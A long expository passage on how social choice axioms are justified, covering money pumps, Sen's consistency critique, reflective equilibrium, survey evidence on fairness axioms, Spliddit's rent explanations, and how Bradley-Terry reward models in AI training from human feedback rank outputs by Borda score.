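Suppose Nadia prefers a fern to a cactus, a cactus to an orchid, and an orchid to a fern. She owns an orchid. A dealer offers her a cactus for the orchid and one pound. The difference is worth more than a pound to her, so she accepts. She then pays a pound to swap the cactus for a fern, and another pound to swap the fern for an orchid. She now has an orchid again and has lost three pounds.

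This argument doesn't rely on our finding transitivity obvious, but it assumes that Nadia can't foresee the later offers. If she knows about all three, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave her with an orchid. She prefers the cactus, so she takes the first offer and refuses the second. She has then paid one pound for a cactus, a trade she is happy with.

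In 2020 the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a version that works even if she plans ahead. Suppose Nadia owns a fern, and the dealer tells her what he will do.

1. She can pay him one pound to leave, and keep the fern.
2. If she doesn't, he will offer her a cactus for the fern, free of charge.
3. If she refuses the cactus, he will offer her an orchid for the fern, also free, and then leave.

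Nadia would accept the orchid at the last step, because she prefers it to the fern. Refusing the cactus would therefore leave her with the orchid, and she prefers the cactus, so she would accept it. This means that if she doesn't pay at the first step, she will end up with the cactus. She prefers the fern to the cactus by more than a pound, so she pays. Yet she could have kept the fern for nothing by refusing both swaps.

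Nadia could still avoid the loss by resolving at the start to refuse everything and keeping to that plan. Defenders of the argument reply that when the dealer holds out the orchid, she has no reason to refuse it, since she prefers it to the fern. Philosophers disagree about whether resolutions can give people new reasons. If they can, this reply fails.

The argument is weaker for groups, even if it succeeds for individuals. The three trustees who wanted different libraries could lose money in the same way. Suppose they have commissioned a medium library, and their architect charges 1,000 pounds for each redesign. Ivy and Kim vote to make it small, Jack and Kim then vote to make it large, and Ivy and Jack vote to make it medium again. The trustees have spent 3,000 pounds and have the same plan as before, although each has transitive preferences.

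In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected to Arrow that rationality is a property of individuals, and that we have no reason to expect a group's decisions to be consistent in the way one person's can be. The wasted 3,000 pounds is a reason to stop the trustees from cycling through the same options, but a rule against reopening decisions would do that without giving the group a transitive ranking. The money pump therefore offers only weak support for Arrow's ordering condition.

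### The last apple in the bowl

The money pump also depends on Nadia's aims. If she enjoyed haggling with the dealer, she might consider the three pounds well spent. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that this dependence is unavoidable, because we can't determine whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

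One common consistency condition applies the idea of Nash's independence axiom to one person's choices. Under this condition, losing options the person did not choose should not change what they pick. A guest can violate this seemingly reasonable condition just by being polite. She is passed a bowl containing two apples and takes one. If the bowl had contained only that apple, she would have taken nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one.

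The condition can also fail because a menu gives the chooser information about the options. In an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak, and he chooses salmon because he doubts the cook can cook a good steak. The waiter then mentions snails and frogs' legs. The man dislikes both, but now thinks the cook must be skilled, so he orders the steak.

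Sen's more general point is that choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other by themselves. "It is raining" and "it is not raining" are contradictory whatever anyone wants, but taking an apple on one occasion and declining one on another conflict only in light of what the person was trying to do.

As with Diamond's coin toss, one can defend the condition by describing the options more fully, so that taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple when another is left. But if we allow unlimited redescription, the condition again becomes empty. John Broome's example of Maurice illustrates this for transitivity. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, but he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. He explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could go to the mountains, but not if he could go to Rome. If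 staying at home after refusing the mountains and staying at home after refusing Rome are different options, his preferences contain no cycle. We could remove Nadia's cycle in the same way, by treating a fern chosen over a cactus as a different option from a fern offered against an orchid.

Some critics conclude that economists' rationality axioms have no normative content. Whether we accuse Maurice of a cycle depends on whether we think his concern about cowardice makes sense, and once we have decided that, the axiom seems to add nothing. People can also be irrational without violating any such axiom. In the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a woman says that her camera is upstairs, so she is going downstairs to get it.

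In *Rationality of belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012) make a parallel complaint about beliefs. They argue that internal consistency is too weak a standard in some ways and too strong in others. It is too weak because irrational beliefs can also be consistent. For example, someone who thinks the moon controls the stock market can still assign consistent probabilities.

The critics go too far if they mean that the axioms exclude nothing. Broome suggests treating two outcomes as different only if the difference between them could justify a preference. Fear of being a coward might pass this test. The mere fact that a dealer also offered a cactus probably wouldn't, so Nadia still violates transitivity. But deciding which differences can justify a preference requires a judgement about what matters. Anyone who defends an axiom as a requirement of rationality therefore relies on such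 judgements, and in social choice they may be exactly what people disagree about. In Diamond's coin toss, for example, the two sides disagree about whether it matters that Hugo had a chance.

### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

If neither self-evidence nor consistency is enough, axioms may get their support partly from their consequences. This happens in reflective equilibrium, where principles and judgements about cases are adjusted to fit each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the idea in 1955 for rules of logic, and Rawls named it and made it central to ethics. The beliefs must be consistent, and some must also support or explain others. Any belief can be revised, whether it concerns a principle or a case.

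The philosopher Norman Daniels developed the method further and stressed that it can lead to surprising moral conclusions. Suppose someone thinks that rationing medical treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then she notices that everyone ages, but people do not change race. A policy that treats the old and the young differently may therefore treat everyone the same over a whole life. She may decide that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable, even though she did not start with a principle that permitted it.

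A theorem can have a similar effect. Someone who is sure about the train and the blue cars has a reason to doubt the independence axiom after seeing Pattanaik and Xu's proof about freedom, although she has learned no new moral fact. If the theorem had instead derived a conclusion she already found plausible from axioms she accepted, the axioms and the conclusion would both have gained some support.

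Rawls used the method on his own theory. He said that if people choosing without knowing their own place in society picked principles that clashed with our considered judgements, we should revise the conditions of the choice. The philosopher R. M. Hare complained that this rigs the contract. Thomson's warning against starting from a favourite rule is similar.

Rawls's defence depends on a distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, principles only have to fit our judgements about cases. In a wide one, they must also withstand comparison with rival theories and fit our other beliefs, such as those about what people are like and whether a society could keep to the principles. The conditions of Rawls's contract need support from these other beliefs, including the belief that citizens are free and equal. Similarly, a theorist can reasonably revise an axiom after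 seeing what it implies, provided there is a reason for the new version besides its giving the right result.

List and Valentini point out that the method may lead to no equilibrium or to several, and that the order in which we consider things may determine where we end up. Suppose one student of population ethics first learns the principle that adding people with good lives can't make things worse, becomes attached to it, and reluctantly accepts the repugnant conclusion. Another first reads a description of a vast population living on potatoes and Muzak, and later rejects the principle because of it. Each student's beliefs may be consistent and support one another, and the theorem that links the principle to the conclusion is compatible with both sets of beliefs.

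Hare and another utilitarian, Richard Brandt, made the more basic objection that our moral judgements may come from upbringing, prejudice or superstition, and that making them coherent doesn't make them any more credible.

Agreement between sources can increase their credibility, but only if they have some to begin with and are at least partly independent. Suppose three witnesses answer a yes-or-no question to which both answers are equally likely at first. If each is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, then when all three agree there is a 77 per cent chance that they are right. If each is right only half the time, their agreement leaves the chance at 50 per cent. If each is right 60 per cent of the time but two of them merely repeat what the first one said, the chance stays at 60 per cent. Our judgements about axioms and about cases may lack this independence,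 since the same upbringing can produce both.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that their critics have the same problem. Brandt wanted to base moral principles on the desires people would have after thorough exposure to facts and logic. But society shapes our desires as much as it shapes our moral judgements, and facts and logic alone can't remove that influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we keep our judgements in mathematics and logic even though we have no causal story about how we come to make reliable ones.

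The second reply is less convincing than the first, because mathematicians agree about proofs far more than people agree about justice. Together the replies show that nobody can do ethics without initially giving some trust to judgements they can't prove, but they don't show that any particular judgement deserves that trust. A person can sometimes test whether a judgement does, for example by asking whether she would still find an axiom compelling if it worked against her interests.

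### Philosophers for the principles, economists for the proofs

If axioms need support from moral reflection, it might be sensible to leave that reflection to moral philosophers. In *Social choice and just institutions* (2007), Fleurbaey proposed a division of labour in which philosophers supply principles of fairness, while social choice theorists formulate them precisely and derive their implications. This would answer Dowding's complaint that formal writers start from naive accounts of a concept, and it would let philosophers learn what their principles commit them to without proving theorems themselves.

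But the two jobs are hard to separate. Suppose a philosopher argues that people should have equal resources, and an economist turns this into an axiom: if one person has more of every good than another, transferring some of a good from the first to the second is an improvement, as long as the first still has at least as much of every good as the second. The economist adds the Pareto principle, including the condition that two allocations are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them.

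Now suppose Lena considers an apple as good as four pears, while Marek considers a pear as good as four apples.

| Allocation | Lena's share | Marek's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 apples, 6 pears | 1 apple, 5 pears |
| 2 | 4 apples, 6 pears | 2 apples, 5 pears |
| 3 | 5 apples, 2 pears | 6 apples, 4 pears |
| 4 | 5 apples, 3 pears | 6 apples, 3 pears |

In the first allocation, Lena has more of both fruits, so giving Marek one of her apples is an improvement and leads to the second allocation. Both of them find the third allocation exactly as good as the second. In the third, Marek has more of both fruits, so giving Lena one of his pears is an improvement and leads to the fourth. The fourth allocation should therefore be better than the first, but both of them prefer the first. Lena's share is worth 26 pears in the first and 23 in the fourth. Marek's is worth 21 apples in the first and 18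 in the fourth.

Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy published an example of this kind of conflict in 2003. Theorists can avoid it by weakening the transfer axiom so that it applies only to people with the same tastes, or only when one person has more than an equal share of everything and the other has less. Each restriction is compatible with the Pareto principle, but the two express different ideas about what equality of resources is for. The philosopher may never have considered which to choose, because the question arises only after someone has formulated the axiom and found the conflict. If the economist picks whichever version gives the neatest theorem, she has made a moral choice without defending it.

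In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), Mongin argues that economists can't confine their value judgements in the way such a division requires. He rejects the common view that these judgements are few, easy to find and separable from judgements of fact. One of his reasons is that many of the terms economists use both describe and evaluate. Suppose one economist says that people with enough food, basic education and health care are not poor, and another says that they are poor if they can't satisfy any further needs. They disagree about a fact, whether these people are poor, but only because they disagree about how bad it is to have nothing beyond the necessities.

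Mongin takes another example from the origins of Arrow's theorem. Arrow wanted to refute the welfare economics of Abram Bergson, so he had to reconstruct Bergson's position as a complete set of conditions. He included independence, although, according to Mongin, nothing in Bergson's work supports this. The only explanation Mongin can find is that Arrow thought the condition so compelling that Bergson would have to accept it. If so, Arrow brought his own values into the argument while seeming only to describe Bergson's.

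Economists sometimes answer that welfare economics is neutral because it is only mathematics. Mongin replies that explaining why its theorems matter requires evaluative terms, and that this explanation belongs in welfare economics too. Thomson's claim that working out the implications of value judgements is value-free science therefore holds for the deduction but not for all the work that accompanies it.

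Mongin thinks that some of what economists say is not evaluative. He compares an economist who states a value without endorsing it to an actor who speaks Hamlet's lines, since neither is making the judgement that the words express. A theorist can likewise prove what follows from an axiom she rejects. But she makes value judgements of her own when she decides which axioms are worth studying or how to repair one that has led to a contradiction. Fleurbaey's proposal is still useful if both sides expect to pass the principles back and forth, and if the economist says openly which choices are hers.

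### The word "justification"

The legal scholar Matthew Adler states the clarifying view well. He calls social choice theory a powerful tool for thinking about how to combine preferences, but says the problems come from elsewhere, such as normative ethics or political theory. List and Valentini's distinction between a theory and the support for it suggests the same view. They count Rawls's principles and everything that follows from them as his theory, and his thought experiment about the contract as support for it. The axioms in a characterization are together equivalent to the rule, so on this account they seem to belong to the theory, and they still need support.

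A supporter of the grounding view can agree with this and still say that the proof provides a reason. Suppose a shopper knows the price of each of the 30 items in her trolley. The prices determine the total, but until she adds them up she has no good reason to believe that it is £84.20 rather than £91. The clarifying view is correct that all the support for the total comes from the prices, and the grounding view is correct that the addition gives her a reason she didn't have before. A proof adds nothing to what makes a principle correct, but it can add a great deal to what entitles a person to believe it, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about which of the two "justification" means.

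Supporters of the coherence view focus on how the shopper responds if the total comes to £4,000. She will check her addition, but she will also suspect that she has misread a price, because she knows roughly what groceries cost. Supporters of the clarifying and grounding views can accept this too, as long as they think she does know roughly what groceries cost.

In ethics, people often dispute whether judgements about particular cases count as evidence against a principle. Hare and Brandt would give them no weight. Rawls thought it possible, but very unlikely, that someone could state moral principles so compelling that we would prefer them to all our earlier judgements about cases. If Hare and Brandt are right, someone who accepts transitivity and the addition and equalizing steps should also accept the repugnant conclusion, however terrible it sounds. If case judgements count as evidence,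 she may reasonably give up the addition step instead. People could agree on a definition of justification and still disagree about which she should do.

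## Whether people accept the axioms, and what acceptance justifies

A philosopher who doubts her own judgements about axioms could ask other people for theirs. Voting rules and tax systems apply to people who have never studied philosophy, and an axiom might gain authority if those people accept it. Thomson's test is whether the man on the street would endorse the idea behind an axiom. Theorists usually imagine his answer, but since the 1980s some researchers have asked people directly.

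Gaertner and Schokkaert (2012) argue in *Empirical Social Choice* that axioms are well suited to questionnaire research. A whole theory of justice is too complicated to put in a questionnaire, but each axiom is a single requirement that most people can understand. Surveys may help us decide whether an axiom is fair, but not whether a list of axioms is consistent, which is a mathematical question.

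Asking the public may also correct a bias. Inoue, Shimizu and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective equilibrium in practice and model selection*, observe that political philosophers often assume ordinary people share their intuitions, and that critics suspect the philosophers of choosing intuitions to suit their theories. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, worry about intuitions that come only from highly educated professors with incomes in the top 10%.

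### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked 163 young men and women how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. Given five divisions to choose from, 82 per cent gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith the rest, which would give each of them 800 milligrams. Only 2 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, although this produces the largest total, 1,800 milligrams.

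Another 122 people divided the same fruit, but now the numbers described tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Only 28 per cent chose the division that equalizes the benefits, while 35 per cent chose the one with the largest total benefit.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then gave new groups versions in which Smith benefited less. Jones's benefit was always 100 milligrams per grapefruit or 100 cents per pound.

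| What the numbers describe | Smith's benefit from each fruit | People asked | Equal benefits | Largest total | Another division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Needs | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% | 15% |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Needs | 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% | 50% |

In a model that contains only utilities, the first two rows are the same problem. Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared nine rules, including utilitarianism, several versions of the bargaining solutions, and maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Each rule must give the same answer to both problems, but the two groups gave very different answers. This counts against welfarism as an account of what people think.

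A welfarist could reply that the utilities were not identical. Respondents may have doubted that what someone would pay for a grapefruit measures how much good it does him, even though they knew that Jones and Smith were in the same tax bracket. We could also add labels to the model to mark one problem as being about needs and the other as being about tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel accept that labels would work for their invented cases but doubt that they would work in general, because most real claims are mixed. A sculptor's claim to expensive materials, for example, may be based on need, taste, or productivity.

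Lowering Smith's benefit helps to separate rules that agree on the original problem. If neither man gets anything unless they agree, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives Jones eight grapefruit in that problem, as maximin does. When Smith's benefit falls to 20 milligrams, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution still gives Jones eight, but maximin gives him only four, and 82 per cent of respondents agreed with maximin. When the benefit falls to 9.1, maximin gives Jones only two grapefruit, and most respondents rejected that division. So people can choose the maximin division in one case without accepting an axiom that gives absolute priority to the worst off.

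### A transfer that many students rejected

Other researchers have asked about axioms more directly. One of the most common axioms for comparing income distributions is the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. It holds that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, as long as the transfer doesn't reverse their positions and nobody else's income changes.

Schokkaert and Tarroux review a study by Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell, who questioned 620 students in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv. The students compared economic programmes for an imaginary country. In one question, the incomes of five otherwise identical people were 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 under one programme and 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13 under the other. By the transfer principle the second is better, because it moves one unit from the person with 7 to the person with 4. Only 47 per cent of the students answered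 in line with the principle. When Amiel and Cowell then described such a transfer in words, 33 per cent agreed that it was an improvement. The students could change their numerical answers afterwards, but few did.

These students may have had a good reason for their answer. The transfer widens the gap between the poorest person and the next poorest from 3 to 4, and someone who thinks the poorest person is harmed by falling further behind could reasonably oppose it. Almost everyone approved when the money went from the richest person to the poorest.

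This also suggests a defence of the principle. Amiel and Cowell asked about incomes, but many theorists want to apply the principle to well-being. If the poorest person's well-being falls when a neighbour gets ahead, the transfer of income is not simply a transfer of well-being, so a student could reject the principle for incomes but accept it for well-being. However, this defence makes the axiom harder to use, because we would have to know how everyone feels about everyone else's income to apply it to a tax.

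Schokkaert and Tarroux also describe a laboratory experiment with 252 students in Hannover, in which Stefan Traub and colleagues found somewhat higher support for the transfer principle. Some students ranked 12 income distributions knowing that their ranking might determine what five other students in the room would earn. They agreed with the principle in 62 per cent of the comparisons that tested it. Others ranked the distributions without knowing which of the five incomes they would get, and they agreed in 58 per cent.

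How far people appear to accept an axiom can depend heavily on the method used to test it. Applied to incomes, the Pareto principle holds that raising one person's income while lowering nobody's is an improvement. Students in Traub's experiment chose in line with this principle in more than 80 per cent of the relevant comparisons, but only about 54 per cent of Amiel and Cowell's students agreed with it. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that people in a laboratory may assume the point is to earn as much as possible.

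A Finnish survey by Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo found an even larger effect of wording. It estimated how much more valuable people consider an extra euro when it goes to someone with half the income. When the question was about a tax on high earners, with part of the money lost before it reached the poor, the typical respondent's answer implied less than 1.4 times as valuable. When the question was about two possible outcomes of wage negotiations, the answer implied more than eight times as valuable. Respondents may have thought that a tax takes away what people have earned, or they may have distrusted the government. Either way, we can't infer a single degree of concern for equality from such answers.

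In separate studies, Gaertner and Schokkaert have also tested the device behind Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem, in which a person chooses as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner asked some students to judge incomes in five regions as outsiders and others to imagine landing in one of the regions at random. The outsiders generally followed the transfer principle more often, except among students in Israel. Kris Bosmans and Schokkaert asked about salaries at two firms that were each hiring 100 graduates, and again outsiders and people who imagined being hired gave different answers. Only 10 to 13 per cent of the respondents satisfied the axioms of expected utility theory, which Harsanyi's observer has to satisfy.

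Harsanyi could fairly reply that his observer is an ideal that these students did not meet. But he could then no longer claim that his premises describe how people already think about impartial choice.

### Endorsing an axiom and then breaking it

Most of these studies record a first reaction. If people accept an axiom and then learn that one of their own choices violates it, they might decide that the choice was a mistake, or that the axiom was. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. They studied individual choices between gambles for small sums of money, so their results aren't direct evidence about axioms for collective decisions.

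Participants first considered six axioms, including transitivity and the independence axiom for gambles. They saw each axiom as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles, and decided whether they wanted to use it as a rule for determining their choices. Someone who picked transitivity, for instance, and then chose A over B and B over C, would automatically receive A rather than C. Between 82 and 90 per cent picked each axiom. To check that participants weren't agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would give the same person C rather than A. Only 5 to 15 per cent picked each of these.

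The participants then made 33 choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck took from earlier studies in which people often violated the axioms. People who had picked an axiom violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not picked it, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each axiom they had picked beside their choices that violated it. They could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or do neither.

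In 47 per cent of these cases they changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13 per cent they dropped the axiom and kept their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards.

But in 37 per cent of the cases, people still wanted the rule applied on their behalf and also kept a choice that conflicted with it. They may have regarded the axiom as a good guide with exceptions. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that someone who finds decisions tiring could pick a rule that is right most of the time, so picking a rule need not mean treating it as a strict requirement.

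*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse, by contrast, found that participants often kept choices that violated an axiom because they considered those choices reasonable in the circumstances. It also cites critics who think Nielsen and Rehbeck's design may exaggerate how much force the axioms have. Even if the design is sound, it is easy to change one's mind about a gamble worth a few dollars, and someone who learns that her axioms imply the repugnant conclusion may be much less willing to keep them.

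### Explaining the rent to a tenant

People may also want reasons for a decision after it has gone against them. Procaccia (2019), in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*, argues that theorists usually choose axioms to persuade whoever is designing a procedure, but that in practice axioms should mainly be used to explain results to the participants.

Procaccia helped create Spliddit, a free website that divides rent and other shared costs or goods. Tenants enter how much each room is worth to them, and the website assigns the rooms and sets the prices. Its division is envy-free, meaning no tenant would prefer another room at that room's price. Each tenant receives a personal explanation.

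| Room | Worth to the tenant | Price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master bedroom (her room) | $535 | $290 | $245 gain |
| Basement | $64 | $554 | $490 loss |
| Second floor | $401 | $156 | $245 gain |

The tenant can check this in a minute. She doesn't have to understand the algorithm or trust anyone else's valuations, because the explanation uses only her own numbers and the prices. If she thinks nobody should have to envy a housemate, she has a reason to accept the result.

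But the explanation doesn't show why she should pay exactly 290 dollars. If she paid ten dollars less and her housemates each paid five dollars more, she would still envy nobody. Spliddit needs a further principle to choose among envy-free divisions, and she may want a reason for that principle too.

Procaccia believes that such explanations make people more likely to accept a division. He calls his evidence anecdotal, but points out that Spliddit had more than 124,000 users between November 2014 and April 2018. The service was popular, but users may have come because it was free and easy to use.

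Procaccia is less optimistic about voting. We can explain a Condorcet winner's victory by pointing to the head-to-head votes, but some elections have no Condorcet winner. Reinforcement and monotonicity are harder to use in explanations because they connect the actual ballots to ballots that nobody cast. RoboVote, a voting website that Procaccia also helped create, instead uses methods that optimize a measure of how good the winner is. Some groups that used it for important decisions, such as choosing papers for an award, wrote to ask for a better explanation. Sometimes the outcome happened to be a Condorcet winner, and Procaccia's team could give that as the explanation.

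### Two justifications for one election

Computer scientists have tried to generate explanations for voters automatically. Procaccia mentions an algorithm by Olivier Cailloux and Ulle Endriss that can justify any result of the Borda count, though he thinks people may not be able to follow its arguments. In 2020 Arthur Boixel and Endriss proposed a definition of justification that doesn't depend on a particular voting rule. A justification consists of a set of axioms and a set of instances of those axioms, where an instance is what an axiom requires for particular ballots. The instances must together force the outcome, and every one of them must be needed to do so. The axioms must come from a list that the audience accepts, and at least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms in the set.

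In the election where three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, a justification for electing A needs only one instance of one axiom. A is the Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency requires A to be the only winner.

A justification for electing B is longer and uses anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto principle, reinforcement, cancellation and faithfulness, all of which the Borda count satisfies.

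1. Imagine four more voters. Two rank C over A over B, and two rank B over A over C. Every pair of options is evenly matched among these four, so by cancellation all three options tie. By reinforcement, whoever wins among all nine voters must also win among the original five.
2. Six of the nine can form a group in which two rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. Each option stands first, second and third equally often, so by anonymity and neutrality all three tie.
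3. Three voters remain. One ranks A over B over C, and two rank B over A over C. If we take the first of these with one of the others, the Pareto principle excludes C, and anonymity and neutrality require A and B to tie. The last voter alone would elect B, by faithfulness. By reinforcement, B wins among the three.
4. Since the other six tie, reinforcement makes B the only winner among the nine, and therefore among the original five.

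This argument is valid, but Procaccia's complaint applies to it, because to follow it A's supporters have to care about four hypothetical voters and three hypothetical groups.

Each of the two sets of axioms is consistent, but no rule satisfies all seven axioms. Someone could still find all seven plausible when she reads them one at a time, and we could then give her a justification for A and another for B. She would have to give up at least one axiom, and the fact that she accepted them all doesn't determine which.

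Explanations can still change how people feel about a result. In 2022 Sharadhi Alape Suryanarayana, David Sarne and Sarit Kraus published experiments with more than 600 participants on elections with ranked ballots. They compared explanations that a program built from desirable properties of voting rules with explanations that other people wrote. When the candidate participants liked least won, both kinds made them more satisfied with the result and more willing to accept it. The program's explanations did about as well as the human ones on these measures, and left fewer participants believing that someone else should have won.

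This supports Procaccia's hunch that explanations help people accept a decision. But an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the best option won. If the five voters heard the argument for only one option, A or B, they might be content with that option.

### When people accept something unjust

People can also see exactly what an axiom implies and accept it even though it is unjust. In 1959 about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum refused to let women vote in federal elections. They understood the consequences of counting only men's votes, but their acceptance did not make the arrangement fair.

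The women's acceptance was missing, which is a good objection to the referendum. But including everyone isn't always enough, because people sometimes accept rules that harm them. Some Swiss women campaigned against their own right to vote. People may accept an injustice because they have grown used to it or have concluded that they can't change it.

Something similar can happen when people divide rent. Suppose a tenant would love the master bedroom but can offer only 300 dollars for it because she needs the rest of her money for food. If it is priced at 450 dollars, she would rather have the cheap basement, so she does not envy the housemate who takes the master bedroom at that price. She could read an accurate explanation of this on a website and might agree that the division is fair. Someone who thinks housemates should share rent according to their incomes would say the explanation leaves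 out what is unfair about the division.

So a survey can't establish that an axiom is correct, and the researchers who conduct surveys mostly don't claim that it can. Schokkaert and Tarroux say that majority support doesn't make a view of justice acceptable. They treat the answers as challenges to the theorist. For example, a theorist who learns that half of the students reject the transfer principle should ask whether they noticed something she missed, such as the widening gap between the poorest person and the second-poorest. The gap would then be her reason to revise the axiom, and it would be just as good a reason if only one student had thought of it.

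Inoue and colleagues also used a survey to compare prioritarianism with sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough. Under their statistical criterion, a principle scores better the more closely it fits people's answers and worse the more variables it needs to do so. A refined version of sufficientarianism was no more plausible than prioritarianism by this measure, and they conclude that philosophers should re-examine some of the intuitions behind it. This is a sensible way to use the result, because a principle could score well just because the respondents all share the same prejudice.

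### What agreement can do instead

Acceptance may help make a decision legitimate, meaning that a group may treat it as binding on members who disagree, even if acceptance doesn't make an axiom correct. Suppose three housemates read how Spliddit works and agree to use it. After seeing the prices, one decides they should have shared the rent in proportion to income. She may be right about fairness. But she had a real chance to object beforehand, the others relied on her agreement, and she would have expected them to pay if they had changed their minds. These are good reasons for her to pay her share this month and argue for a different rule before the next lease.

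The best reason to give weight to what people accept is that they need some way to act together while they go on disagreeing about justice. If a theorist imposes a rule on them because she finds its axioms compelling, the rule may be correct, but they can fairly ask what gives her the right to decide. She can't answer by repeating the proof, since they may reject its axioms.

Legitimacy is also different from political feasibility. Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that in a democracy it is nearly impossible to put a theory of justice into practice without enough public support, so even someone who thinks the public is wrong needs to know what people believe. But a government could win support for a policy by lying about it, which would make the policy feasible without making it legitimate.

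The housemates' agreement has force because they knew what they were agreeing to, could have refused, and were the people who would have to pay. A questionnaire usually lacks most of these features. The students in Bonn and Tel Aviv gave opinions about an imaginary country and did not agree to be bound by anything. Their answers can't make a tax on other people legitimate, although a survey might help a parliament learn what its citizens would object to.

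People also rarely all agree on an axiom. Suppose 47 per cent accept it and 53 per cent do not. Schokkaert and Tarroux note that society still needs an acceptable procedure for combining conflicting attitudes. Anyone who consults the public about the values of an AI system has the same problem. We could put the axiom to a majority vote, but majority rule has axioms of its own, and a vote on whether to use majority rule would also need a rule.

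In practice, groups avoid the regress by settling on a procedure before they know whom it will favour. If the five voters had all agreed in advance to use the Borda count, B would be the legitimate winner, even though three of them prefer A. Those three could cite Condorcet consistency as a reason to change the rule before the next election, but not to throw out this result. If the five had not agreed on a rule, and the chair had looked at the ballots and then picked axioms under which B wins, she could give the three the same four-step argument. They would have no reason to accept it, because she could have justified electing A just as easily.

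## The voting rule inside AI training from human feedback

The people whose judgements shape an AI system rarely get to choose the voting rule that combines those judgements, because the rule is part of a training method that engineers usually describe as statistics. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that identifies this rule and tests it against axioms.

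### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer shows annotators two outputs from a language model for the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every output a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

Most developers fit the scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the probability that an annotator prefers x is

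P(x beats y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

where exp(r) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Outputs with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The best-fitting scores are those that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

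The formula treats annotators as imperfect judges of quality on a single scale, and their disagreements as random error. But annotators can also disagree because they want different things. Giving each output a single score then aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way.

### Ranking by average win rate

Suppose the five voters from the first example are annotators, and A, B and C are outputs. Three annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. If everyone compares every pair, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other two outputs, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 0.7. C's average is 0.2. These averages are the Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2 divided by ten, the number of comparisons in which each output appears.

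If we set C's score at 0, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. Training therefore favours B, although three of the five annotators prefer A.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No scores can reproduce all three percentages, but the fitted scores reproduce the average win rates. For example, A's predicted win rates of 42 and 78 per cent average 60 per cent, the same as in the data.

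The same thing happens in general. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for an ideal case with unlimited data on every pair, where each output can have any score. In this case, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their average win rates, that is, by their Borda scores.

Raising one output's score slightly improves the fit for the comparisons it won and worsens it for those it lost. These effects cancel exactly when the output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. At the best fit they must cancel for every output, since otherwise a small change in some score would improve the fit. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted average win rate, because it has a better chance against any opponent. So ranking outputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

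The equation behind this proof goes back to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for human feedback in 2024.

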